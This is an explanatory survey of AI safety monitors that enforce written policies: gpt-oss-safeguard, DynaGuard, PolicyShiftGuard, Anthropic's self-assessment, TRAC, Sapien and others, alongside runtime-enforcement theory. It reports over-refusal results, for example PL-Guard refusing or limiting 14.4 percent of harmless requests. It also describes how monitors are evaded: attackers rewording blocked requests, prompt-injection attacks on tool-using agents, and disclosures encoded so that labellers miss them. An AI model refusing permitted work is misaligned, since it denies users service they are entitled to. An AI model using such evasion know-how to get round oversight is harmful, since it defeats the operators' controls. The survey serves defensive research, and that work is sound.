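In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters that anyone can download and run. The operator supplies a policy and the content to judge. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a label in the format the policy specifies. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include language that doesn't reflect the policy.

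OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. The bank's rule might look like this:

```
INSTRUCTIONS
Decide whether the assistant's last reply breaks this policy.
Return 1 if it does and 0 if it does not.

DEFINITIONS
Verified: the record shows a successful identity check for this customer.
Reveal: give all or part of the number in any form, including words,
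codes and hints.

VIOLATES (1)
Revealing an account number to anyone except its owner, or to its
owner before verification.

SAFE (0)
Revealing the number to its verified owner.
Giving a date, a telephone number or a reference code.

EXAMPLES
A caller who gave only a name hears "it starts with four four seven": 1
A verified customer hears her own number: 0
```

A half-page written policy covers the spelled-out digits that a pattern misses, the dates that a pattern wrongly blocks, and the exception for the verified owner. To apply the exception, the monitor still relies on the bank's record of the identity check.

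The guide also shows how a policy written for people may have to change. OpenAI advises writers to avoid "generally" and "usually", to state which rule wins when two conflict, and to send ambiguous cases to a person. Early testing suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the model can give reasonable results with about 10,000. OpenAI suggests compressing each longer policy to 300 to 600 tokens. A bank with a long compliance manual would then have two texts again, the manual and the summary that the monitor reads. Someone would have to check that they agree, though this is still easier than comparing a manual with a classifier's weights.

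OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with a strict policy and loosens it as it learns more about the risks. OpenAI says this is faster than retraining a classifier. However, safety reasoning took up to 16 percent of total compute in some launches. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that.

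### How accurate the verdicts are

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model had to judge a text under several policies at once:

| Model | Texts with every label correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
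| gpt-oss-120b, without the policy training | 32.5% |

These figures understate accuracy on individual policies, because one wrong label makes the whole answer count as wrong. Suppose each text came with ten policies, and the larger safeguard model had an independent 92.6 percent chance of getting each one right. It would get all ten right 0.926¹⁰ ≈ 46 percent of the time. On the same assumptions, gpt-5-thinking would be right on about 92.0 percent of policies and Safety Reasoner on 93.7 percent, so a nine-point gap in the table could come from a gap of less than two points per policy. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so this is only an illustration. The score also combines misses with false blocks, which a bank would want to see separately.

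The training clearly helped, since the larger model scored almost 14 points higher than the version without it. But OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and OpenAI suggests training such a classifier for more complex risks.

*Iris Content Guard* (2026) offers more recent evidence for trained classifiers. Iris scores conversations in 14 fixed harm categories and does not read a policy. When each monitor could flag at most 5 percent of safe items, Iris caught 93.2 percent of harmful replies, while the best of seven open competitors caught 65.7 percent. Models that reason from a prompt did much worse under this limit than without it, because nearly all their scores were close to 0 or 1. For example, if 8 percent of safe replies score above 0.99, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would still block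 all of them, so the operator has little room to reduce false alarms by accepting more missed harms. However, the Iris developers used their own test, which covered harms they had trained Iris to detect.

### Rules that were not in the training data

A policy-reading model is useful only if it can apply rules it has never encountered. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) tested this with rules that mostly lie outside the usual safety categories, such as "Do not give discounts" or a 60-day limit on returns. They collected about 5,000 rules, combined them into 40,000 policies and had language models write conversations that followed or broke them. Their test set has 543 conversations, and none of its rules appear in the training set. The median test policy has ten rules, and one has 91.

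Hoover and colleagues measured performance by F1, which combines the share of flagged conversations that were violations with the share of violations that were flagged. A perfect monitor scores 100. Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 73.1, compared with 70.1 for GPT-4o-mini. Five monitors built around fixed harm categories scored between 13.1 and 51.1, even though the researchers gave them custom rules where the monitors allowed it.

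An experiment with a smaller model shows that the ability comes from training on the varied policies. The model scored 26.7 before training and only 33.3 after training on ordinary safety data, but 75.4 after training on the varied policies. A developer evidently can't make a good harm classifier enforce a policy just by pasting the policy into its prompt. Written reasoning mattered much less, since the largest model scored 72.5 when it gave its verdict without reasoning first.

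The explanations also helped another model correct its answers. Hoover and colleagues had their monitor check that model's answers against formatting instructions and explain any violation, then let that model try again. The share of correct answers rose from 57.3 to 63.8 percent. A chat assistant could use such explanations to repair a blocked reply instead of leaving the customer without an answer.

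*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to agents' actions. Whether an action breaks a rule can depend on the rule's exact wording. An agent that tries to delete a file and gets an error from the tool has broken a rule against attempting deletions but not a rule against completing them. Feng and colleagues trained models on pairs of cases like this, in which only the policy or only the recorded actions differed.

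Their 8-billion-parameter model gave the right verdict on 89.5 percent of 1,000 test cases. It caught 82.2 percent of violations and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of compliant cases. In 77.1 percent of cases it also returned exactly the right list of broken rules, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong. Its accuracy dropped on DynaGuard's test, however, and DynaGuard did poorly on AdaGuard's:

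| Model | Accuracy on AdaGuard's test | Accuracy on DynaGuard's test |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |

Guessing would score about 50 percent on either test. DynaGuard learned from conversations, while AdaGuard's test is mostly records of agents using tools, so the drop probably reflects the unfamiliar kind of record as much as the unfamiliar rules. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that the model can handle new settings without further training. The bank should therefore test a monitor on its own conversations, even if the monitor has done well on unseen rules elsewhere.

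### Whether the model follows the text

A model can give the right verdict without using the policy. If a policy forbids weapons recipes and a reply contains one, a model that ignores the policy and applies its own standard of harm will still block the reply. To find out whether a model uses the policy, a tester has to keep the reply the same and change the policy so that the correct verdict changes.

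Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, tested whether models can apply different policies to the same image. A policy for medical education, for example, might permit a picture of a naked body that a policy for a family service forbids. They paired 265 images with such policies to make 2,000 test cases. Three vision models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a medical setting, and fixed rules then determined the correct verdict under each policy. The main measure, the Policy Shift Score, credits a model only when it correctly changes its verdict on the same image as the policy changes.

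| Model | Accuracy | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6 |

People judging the same cases were right 89 percent of the time. F1 alone can miss the problem. If half the cases are violations, a monitor that blocks everything gets an F1 of 67 but a Policy Shift Score of zero. One small general-purpose model had scores close to these, with an F1 of 61.0 and a Policy Shift Score of 2.4.

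A model can score low without having substituted its own idea of harm. It may have missed the relevant detail in the image, or lost track of which of the seven policies in the prompt was relevant. Letting one of the Qwen models reason first raised its shift score from 18.6 to 29.8, which suggests that part of the difficulty was working through the policies. But it also raised the time per image from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds.

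Feng and colleagues found a clearer case of a model disregarding the policy. They gave the written policies from DynaGuard's test to Qwen3Guard, which had learned a fixed set of harm categories. The 8-billion-parameter version caught 6 of 267 violations and had no false positives. It apparently kept checking for the harms it had learned instead of applying the written rules.

Song and colleagues trained their own model specifically to change its verdicts. For each image they took one policy that forbids it and one that permits it, and added this term to the loss:

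```
L_pair = max(0, m − [s(forbidding policy) − s(permitting policy)])
```

Here *s* is the model's score for "unsafe" and *m* is the margin by which the two scores should differ. With a margin of 1 and scores of 2.0 and 1.7, the loss is 0.7. A model that ignores the policy gives both cases the same score, so its loss is always the full margin, however sensible its idea of harm. The training carried over only partly to new kinds of policy, with accuracy falling from 86.3 percent on familiar kinds to 69.9 percent on new ones.

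The bank could run a similar check on text. The monitor could judge a conversation in which a customer's brother hears the account number, once under the current policy and once under a version that lets customers name a relative. If the customer had named her brother, the verdict should change from forbidden to permitted.

### The same policy in different forms

The opposite check is to reword a policy without changing its meaning, in which case the verdicts should stay the same. Park, Kim and Shim (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, compared several ways of giving one policy to gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Their monitor screens what programmers send to a coding agent, rather than what the agent writes, and blocks passwords, personal data and confidential business information. The policy is a plain text file of 106 lines. They tested it on 927 synthetic prompts, and also tried the same content as a JSON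 rubric and a one-line instruction to classify each prompt, with none of the policy's content:

| Form of the policy | Reported accuracy | Sensitive prompts stopped | Harmless prompts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 96.8% | 96.5% | 3.0% |
| JSON rubric | 90.7% | 92.7% | 1.3% |
| One line | 64.6% | 60.1% | 1.6% |

Park and colleagues conclude that prose works significantly better than JSON, perhaps because a model may treat JSON as data instead of instructions. But the reported accuracy figures for JSON and the single line don't match the error rates in the other two columns. The test had 368 sensitive prompts and 559 harmless ones. The JSON version's error rates imply about 27 misses and 7 false blocks, which would make its accuracy 96.3 percent, not the reported 90.7. The same calculation gives about 83 percent for the single line. Park and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.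 If the error rates are right, prose and JSON are almost equally accurate, and the choice mainly affects which error is more common. Giving the model the policy's content clearly helps in either case.

The choice of model made a larger difference than the choice between prose and JSON. With the same prose file, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped 86.4 percent of sensitive prompts and 1.8 percent of harmless ones. Llama 3.1 8B stopped fewer sensitive prompts (64.1 percent) and more harmless ones (14.7 percent). A bank that replaces the model therefore changes what it enforces, even if nobody edits the policy.

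Park and colleagues improved their policy in about 15 minutes by adding ten lines, which supports the advocates' claim that edits are quick. About a third of the prompts were in Korean, so the most useful addition was a rule to block prompts containing Korean markers of confidentiality. That rule also caused three of the 17 false blocks, because ordinary Korean words sounded like the markers. In other languages, the monitor still missed confidential information that carried no explicit marker. A policy-reading model may therefore need rules for particular languages, even if it can converse in all of them.

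A translated policy may not produce the same verdicts as the original. Park and colleagues didn't test this, since they wrote their rules in English and varied the language of the prompts. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on exam questions in 14 languages, but notes that this doesn't measure classification under a policy. The larger model's exam scores at the highest reasoning setting ranged from 60.2 percent in Yoruba to 85.3 percent in Spanish, so a bank that operates in several countries has reason to test each translation. It could have the monitor judge the same conversations under every version of the policy and examine any verdict that changes.

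### Self-assessment with a short instruction

A monitor that rereads a long policy and a long conversation after every reply takes a lot of computation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that leaves out most of the policy text. After Claude has replied, the system adds a short hidden instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little computation because the system has kept the results of processing the conversation (the KV cache), so it only has to process the new instruction and generate the assessment.

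On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger model with a detailed prompt had flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. These figures measure agreement with the stronger model, so they don't count harmful conversations that both missed. Anthropic has used the method since June 2026, and Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

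*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, reports that the assessment takes about ten output tokens and adds less than 2 percent to the computation. It also reports that, across four models of different sizes, the share of violations caught at a 1 percent false-positive rate rose from about 16 percent for the smallest to 96 percent for the largest.

Anthropic taught Claude the rules by training it to produce assessments like the examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had read the rules in full. This method shares a disadvantage with trained classifiers, because Claude can learn the stronger model's mistakes, and editing the rules doesn't by itself change Claude's assessments. But the training seems to carry over to harms it didn't cover. When Anthropic removed all examples of fraud from the training data, the model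 still caught more than 80 percent of fraud cases.

Self-assessment worked less well for blocking replies as they happen. According to 凤凰网, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79 to 54 percent, because attackers who are blocked know to try a different wording. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background and groups the flags by organisation every night, so that its safety team can investigate accounts with repeated serious violations.

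The short instruction can still include a specific rule. For example, if an organisation has permission to look for security flaws in a particular piece of software, an administrator can add that exception to the instruction. Claude then allows work on that software and continues to flag attacks on anything else, with no retraining.

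## The case for formal rules over events labelled by a model

A policy-reading model works out what happened in a conversation and decides whether it broke the rule. Advocates of a mixed design would have the model do only the first and leave the second to logic. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of an assistant that must greet every customer warmly before discussing anything else. Nobody can write a formula for a warm greeting, but a language model can easily recognise one. Once the model has marked where the greeting occurs, a short program can check the order of events, however long the conversation.

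A labeller of this kind could also supply events missing from agents' records. For example, it could label a τ-bench customer's "yes, go ahead" as an "approved" event that a formal rule can refer to.

### How TRAC works

Alamdari and colleagues call their system TRAC, short for Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance. It needs only the inputs and outputs of the model it monitors, so a bank could use it with a model it rents. Suppose the rule is ¬business U greeted, meaning that the assistant must not discuss business until it has greeted the customer. After each of the assistant's turns, TRAC takes four steps:

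1. The labeller reads the conversation so far and lists the propositions that are true at this step.
2. Progression updates the formula.
3. TRAC returns one of the three verdicts.
4. If the formula has changed, TRAC adds the step to a witness, which is a record of the turns, labels and formulas that led to the verdict.

| Assistant's turn | Labels | What remains | Verdict | Added to the witness |
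|---|---|---|---|---|
| "One moment, please." | none | ¬business U greeted | Not yet determined | nothing |
| "Your balance is £40." | business | false | Violated | this turn |

The labeller can be a language model, a trained classifier, ordinary code or a person. The bank could take "verified" directly from its identity-check tool and use a model only to label "reveal".

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound if the labeller never assigns a wrong proposition or omits a relevant one. Under that condition, "violated" means that no continuation of the conversation can satisfy the formula, and "satisfied" means that no continuation can violate it. The theorem doesn't cover a labeller that makes occasional mistakes.

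In the basic version, a final verdict cannot change, so one wrong label can cause a whole conversation to be judged a violation. A variant restarts the formula after every final verdict, which lets the monitor recover from errors and count repeated violations. But when the bank's customer passes the identity check, the account number rule is satisfied and restarts, so the monitor loses its record of the check. It would then block the number that the customer is entitled to hear, unless the labeller marked "verified" as true at every later step.

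### TRAC against models judging alone

Alamdari and colleagues tested the restarting variant on records of agents in three simulated environments. In one, a truck delivers 20 packages under 27 rules about loading and delivery order. The other two are text games, one about cooking and one about science experiments. These games have few rules, but the rules can be awkward. For example, the cooking agent may take the knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps.

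A model judging alone received the record and the rules in English and had to name every rule that each action broke. Some judges also saw examples of compliance and violation. TRAC used the same models, from Qwen 2.5 7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, only to label events. Across 40 runs per method, TRAC had the highest F1 scores, and even with small labellers it did better than the largest models judging alone.

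A third group of judges received the correct labels for every step, but this didn't reliably improve their scores. They evidently had trouble working out what the events implied, even when they were told which events had occurred.

The scoring favoured TRAC in one respect. The researchers counted as correct whatever verdict TRAC gave with perfect labels, so TRAC could lose points only through labelling errors. A judge could also lose points by reading an English rule differently from the person who translated it into LTL. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the formulas captured the rules. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may judge better.

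The labellers were right 98 or 99 percent of the time in the two text games, except for Qwen 2.5 7B, which scored 87 percent in the cooking game. In the truck environment, all six models scored between 77 and 79 percent. Since a small model and a frontier model did equally well there, the errors probably came from the labelling task or its instructions more than from the models' limitations.

### Distance, number of rules and wording

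Alamdari and colleagues removed the labelling problem to find out why judges fail. They generated records of random events, such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", and asked models whether each record satisfied a rule. Because the events were random, a model couldn't guess the answer from knowing, for example, that a payment usually follows an invoice. Half the records satisfied the rule, so guessing would score 50 percent.

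The simple rule was that event A must occur and event B must follow later. Smaller models started to make more errors when the two events were about ten steps apart, and their accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing as the gap grew towards 1,000 steps. Frontier models stayed accurate on this rule but declined in the same way on a complex rule with 16 alternative sequences of events. Longer gaps also meant longer records, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the gap from that of the record's length.

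Accuracy also fell as the number of rules rose from one to 20 and as each step described more objects. Smaller models became less accurate even on simple rules, and frontier models did so on complex ones. An operator could reduce the effect of having many rules by asking about each one separately, but this would take more calls to the model.

To test whether the English wording was to blame, the researchers wrote seven kinds of rule in three ways: informal English, precise English, and precise English with the LTL formula. None of the three reliably improved accuracy across models and rules. This suggests that a bank can't fix a judge's trouble with the order of events by pasting a formula into the judge's prompt. A separate program has to evaluate the formula.

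Informal wording can also mislead by leaving a requirement unclear. The informal version of one of the seven rules prohibits a fox after a square "until a circle appears". A reader could reasonably doubt that a circle has to appear at all, but the precise version requires that one eventually does.

All these judges worked without tools. A model that could write and run a short program might check the order correctly, but it would in effect be building its own version of TRAC. Alamdari and colleagues list model-written monitors as future work.

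### Acting before a violation

An extended version of TRAC tries to prevent violations. At each step, it samples several possible versions of the agent's next three steps and calculates the share that would break a rule. If the assistant reveals an account number before the check in four of ten samples, the estimated risk is 0.4. When the estimate reaches a threshold, the system intervenes in one of three ways. It can sample five outputs and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations, add the remaining requirement to the agent's prompt in plain English, or replace the output with one from a model whose only instruction is to follow the rules.

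The agents in this test already received the rules at every step. Over 40 runs per method, interventions still reduced violation rates without a significant loss in task performance. At least one of the three methods helped in every combination of model and environment, but which one helped, and by how much, varied, so an operator would have to test all three on its own system. Because the interventions don't rule out violations, a bank would still need a monitor that can block the final action.

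### Sapien's policy language

*Sapien* (October 2026) presents a system from Google for general-purpose agents, whose permitted actions depend on what the user has asked for. Before the agent starts, a language model writes a policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation. The model has no access to emails, web pages or anything else an attacker might control. A separate program then checks every tool call against the policy.

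Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the Acme invoice and email Alice a summary of some notes. In simplified notation, the policy might be:

```
( list_invoices@inv
  . send_money(to="Acme", amount=PREDICATE(on_invoice)) )
||
( read_file(path="notes.md")@notes
  . send_email(to="alice", body=PREDICATE(faithful_summary)) )
```

The dot means "then", so the agent can't pay before it has read the invoices. The `||` operator lets the two jobs overlap in any order, and other operators express choice and repetition. `@inv` stores the result of a call under a name. The condition `on_invoice` is a short Python function that compares the proposed amount with the stored invoice. The other condition, `faithful_summary`, can't be ordinary code, so it sends the notes and the draft email to a language model with a yes/no question.

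The language also lets a policy leave some parts unfinished until the agent has more information. If the user says "do the tasks on my to-do list", nobody can write the whole policy before the agent has read the list. The initial policy permits the agent to fetch the list and leaves the rest to be filled in. Once the list arrives, the policy-writing model adds rules for the tasks on it. An attacker who can edit the list can therefore change the policy, but the user did ask the agent to follow the list.

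Sapien enforces the policy by converting it into a finite automaton and tracking the stored values along with the state. Sometimes it has to track several possibilities at once. Suppose both jobs begin with an inbox search and the agent searches for "Bob" and then "Acme". Either search could belong to either job, so Sapien stores both assignments. When the agent forwards the Acme invoice, the condition on that call holds under only one of them, and Sapien discards the other.

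Sapien relies less on a model's answers than TRAC does. The agents' tool calls are already events, and Sapien queried a model about meaning at most about once per task. A wrong "yes" about the summary would let a bad email through, but the email could still go only to Alice. With TRAC and the bank's rule, a false "verified" label would give a stranger access to the account.

### How Sapien performed

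The developers tested Sapien on AgentDojo and on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks across 32 applications. They compared it with an agent that had no policy and with a simple list of permitted tools for each task. On AgentDojo, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy, depending on the model. On the full Toolathlon suite, success stayed within four percent.

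For security, the developers assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, then checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal:

| Test | Attacks blocked by the tool list | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |

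The gap is wider on Toolathlon because the developers wrote its attacks to misuse tools that the task required. A list that forbids such a tool also prevents the task.

More than 80 percent of the attacks that Sapien failed to block depended on meaning, such as what an email said. But the developers assumed that the attacker could fool every model that read untrusted text, so the results measure only the deterministic part of each policy, not its yes/no questions. A real attacker would sometimes fail to fool the model, so the actual protection could be better.

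In ordinary use, the questions also caused some false blocks. In one case, the user referred to a rent "standing order" that the test environment had stored as a one-time payment, and the model refused the update. Writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, often longer than the task itself, while each deterministic check took less than a millisecond.

### Compiling prose into something a program can run

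Sapien writes a new policy for each request, but a bank's compliance rules stay much the same from one customer to the next. *PolicyLLM*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, converts a compliance team's written rules into decision graphs, in which each answer leads to another question or a verdict. Z3, an automatic solver, checks the graphs, and the system then applies them to each output.

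A solver can find contradictory conditions or a verdict that no case could reach, but it can't check whether the graph means what the compliance team wrote. It could therefore miss a dropped word, such as "bulk" in VIGIL's translation.

On a test of policy compliance, PolicyLLM had a recall of 0.72 and a precision of 0.77, the highest of ten methods. If these figures measure how well it detects violations, it missed 28 percent of them, and 23 percent of its alarms were false. This is far from exact enforcement. On a separate test for unsupported statements, PolicyLLM produced none, while other methods had rates from 0.20 to 0.55. Its developers describe the zero rate as specific to the benchmark, not a guarantee.

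Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, offer evidence on which policies benefit from this division of labour. They had Claude Opus 4.7 translate written policies into logic once. For each question, a smaller model then extracted the facts and a solver worked out the answer. They compared this with giving the same smaller model the full policy:

| Policy | Correct with the full policy in the prompt | Correct with extracted facts and a solver |
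|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 1–38% | 61–100% |
| Income tax | 0–10% | 31% |
| Workplace conduct | 95–96% | 93–97% |

The ranges cover four models. The solver helped greatly with airline baggage fees, which depend on facts such as a bag's weight. It made no consistent difference to workplace conduct, because those cases depend mostly on judging whether an employee was harassing someone, and the model made that judgment in both designs. The solver's advantage on the airline and tax cases may be somewhat inflated, since the models that received the full policy averaged under 70 tokens per answer, which left little visible room for arithmetic. All four models also scored exactly 31 percent on income tax with the solver, which suggests that gaps in the translated rules, rather than the models' reading, limited their scores.

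The bank's rule lies between these cases. Logic is well suited to checking the order of events, such as whether verification came before a reveal. But the formula can't determine whether "it starts with the year the war ended" reveals part of an account number, because that depends on what the sentence means.

Some advocates think that logic is too restrictive. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) point out that existing rule formats can't let one answer determine the next question, or count events in passages that the program selects as it runs. Their system uses ordinary Python code to combine small models' answers. It starts with the whole policy as one question. Stronger models then split and reword that question, while other models write new test cases to expose departures from the policy. SCOPE was the most accurate method in most of its tests, and its verdicts barely changed on repeated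 runs, whereas large reasoning models often contradicted their earlier verdicts. But Mazza and Levi give up formal guarantees, because a strong model decides the correct answers to the new test cases.

### When a labelling error changes the verdict

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) objects that guardrails that rely on language models to write or carry out their checks "remain probabilistic and cannot provide guarantees".

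If a labeller is right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it labels 100 events without a mistake with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. To raise that probability to 99 percent, the labeller would have to be right about 99.99 percent of the time.

However, many errors don't affect the verdict. For the bank's rule, the effect depends on when the error occurs:

| Labelling error | Effect on the verdict |
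|---|---|
| Marks a harmless reply "reveal" before anyone is verified | False block |
| Overlooks a disclosure before anyone is verified | Miss |
| Marks a failed identity check "verified" | Miss if a disclosure follows, otherwise none |
| Overlooks a successful identity check | False block if a disclosure follows, otherwise none |
| Makes either error about "reveal" after a successful check | None |

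Suppose the bank takes "verified" from its tool and uses the model to label only "reveal". A customer who passes the check before the assistant's second reply faces a 1 percent chance of a false block, even in a 100-reply conversation, because only the first label matters. A caller who asks general questions and never passes the check faces an 18 percent chance over 20 replies and a 63 percent chance over 100. The same labeller could therefore be acceptable for conversations where the caller passes the check early and useless for long ones where the caller never does.

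If the assistant reveals the number to a stranger in three separate replies, the labeller would miss all three only once in a million conversations, so someone auditing the records would almost certainly find the violation. But a monitor that is supposed to block the disclosure has to catch the first reply, and the labeller misses that reply 1 percent of the time.

In practice, a labeller's errors are unlikely to be independent. A labeller that misses an account number written as the names of fruit will probably miss it every time. If all its errors fell in a few unusual conversations, far more than 37 percent of records would be free of mistakes, but repeated disclosures in those conversations would no longer give the monitor extra chances to catch them.

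An operator can also use the labeller's uncertainty instead of forcing every label to be true or false. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates a probability for each proposition from how likely the model is to answer "True" or "False". A probabilistic logic program then combines these into a probability for each rule. If the probability for any rule against harmful replies exceeds 0.5, the system refuses or rewrites the reply.

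PL-Guard uses only the probability for the rule most likely to have been broken, because many small probabilities can otherwise add up. If ten independent rules each had a 10 percent probability of violation, the probability that at least one was broken would be 65 percent, enough to block a reply even though each rule was unlikely to have been broken.

In a test on 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests, PL-Guard let through harmful replies to 0.5 percent of the harmful requests, compared with 6 percent for a model judging alone. But it also refused or needlessly limited 14.4 percent of the harmless requests, compared with 5.2 percent. That is 11 fewer harmful replies and 23 more harmless requests refused or limited. The result is clearer evidence of a stricter setting than of a better monitor. Making the rules more detailed, by increasing the number of propositions from four to 16, reduced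 harmful replies from 2 to 0.5 percent and needless refusals from 16.4 to 14.4 percent, but going to 24 brought no further gain.

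## Which policies can be enforced without error

Some policies are impossible for any monitor to enforce exactly, though better labellers and classifiers make fewer mistakes. Computer scientists worked out much of this theory long before chatbots, for monitors that watch ordinary programs.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce by stopping

Schneider considered a monitor that observes each step a program is about to take and can respond only by halting the program. Such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

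1. It judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
2. Once a run has broken it, no continuation can repair the breach.
3. Every run that breaks it does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a policy that meets all three conditions a safety property. "Never disclose before verification" is one, because a breach happens at a definite moment, when the assistant discloses the number. The monitor only has to record whether each customer has passed the identity check.

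"Always answer eventually" is a liveness property, a rule that requires something to happen at some point. It is not a safety property because no finite record can show a breach, as with the earlier rule about eventually paying every invoice.

Adding a deadline helps only to a limited extent. "Answer within 30 seconds" is a safety property, since the assistant breaks it as soon as the time runs out without an answer. But Schneider points out that time keeps passing after a program is halted, so a monitor that can only halt the assistant can't enforce the rule. It can enforce "answer within five steps", because a halted assistant takes no more steps, but the customer still gets no answer. Schneider's example from electronic commerce has the same limitation. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except provide the service, but it can't make the seller provide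 it.

The first condition excludes rules about what someone could infer. Suppose a caller asks whether an account number begins with 4, and the assistant replies, "I can't discuss that." If the assistant would have said "No" for any other digit, its refusal reveals that the digit is 4. The monitor can't detect this leak from the record of that run, because the leak depends on what the assistant would have said in a different run. Schneider notes that monitors meant to stop such leaks enforce a stricter rule under which no leak can occur. The bank could, for example, require the same refusal to every question about the number.

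### Holding back and adding actions

A monitor that can only stop a program early is a truncation automaton. *Edit automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can also suppress an action while the program continues, or insert an action of their own. A monitor that can do both is an edit automaton.

Suppose the bank's assistant must issue a receipt after every transfer. This is a liveness property, so a truncation automaton can't enforce it. An edit automaton can hold the transfer back until the receipt is ready:

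| Assistant's action | Actions the monitor is holding | Actions the monitor releases |
|---|---|---|
| transfer | transfer | none |
| look up address | transfer, look up address | none |
| receipt | none | transfer, look up address, receipt |

If the receipt never comes, the transfer never takes effect, and the rule still holds for everything that has left the monitor.

According to Khoury and Hallé's *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2018), a monitor that can hold back any action indefinitely can enforce every "infinite renewal" property. Under such a policy, an infinite run is permitted exactly when it reaches infinitely many points where it could stop without breaking the rule. The receipt rule qualifies because a permitted run reaches such a point each time the assistant has issued every receipt it owes. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties.

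Khoury and Hallé treat this as an upper limit, since real monitors can't hold back every action. In an example they quote from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, check whether the program misuses the reply, and then cancel the email. The address lookup in the table has the same problem. The assistant presumably needs the address before it can write the receipt, so if the monitor holds the lookup, the assistant will never write the receipt.

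The policies a monitor can enforce depend on what it can do to each action. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues separated the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and worked out exactly which policies are enforceable given that division. Khoury and Hallé extended the division to four kinds of action: those a monitor can both insert and block, only insert, only block, or only observe.

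To enforce "always answer eventually", the monitor has to insert an answer, because the customer has already asked the question and holding it back would not help. If any reply counts, the monitor can send "Please call the bank" whenever the assistant has been silent for too long. If the reply has to be correct, the monitor must be able to write a correct one itself, and a monitor with that ability could replace the assistant.

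A monitor's memory also limits which policies it can enforce. In *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021) used edit automata to protect the small computers that run industrial equipment. Their monitors drop wrong commands and issue correct ones when a compromised controller fails to. They tested the monitors on a simulated water treatment plant with five pieces of malware. Among policies that a finite automaton can describe, an edit automaton with finite memory can enforce only those in which every loop of the policy's automaton passes through an acceptable stopping point. The receipt rule meets this condition if the bank allows at most five lookups between the transfer and the receipt, but not if it allows any number, because the monitor would have to store them all.

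Monitors for safety properties can be generated automatically. Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2018) wrote a procedure in *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* that turns any formula in the safety part of a very expressive logic into a monitor that suppresses actions, and proved these monitors correct. In their running example, a server must not accept a second request before it has answered the first, so a monitor can suppress further requests until the answer appears. This rule is about as close as a safety property gets to requiring an answer to every request. It prevents unanswered requests from piling up, but the first one may still wait forever.

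### What the monitor has to compute

A monitor must also be able to decide in finite time whether the policy permits the run so far. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) connected enforcement to computability theory and compared analysing a program before it runs, monitoring it as it runs, and rewriting it beforehand.

Analysing a program before it runs can enforce a policy exactly only if the policy is decidable, meaning some algorithm gives the right verdict on every program in finite time. "Finishes within 100 steps" is decidable, because the analyser can simulate 100 steps on every input the program could read in that time. Deciding whether a program eventually finishes is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in the 1930s. An analyser could approve only programs that finish within 100 steps, but it would then wrongly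 reject every program that finishes later.

Hamlen and colleagues also found that earlier theory had wrongly counted some policies as enforceable. One reason is that the monitor's own response may break the policy. If the bank's monitor can only block replies, it can't enforce "never leave a customer without a reply".

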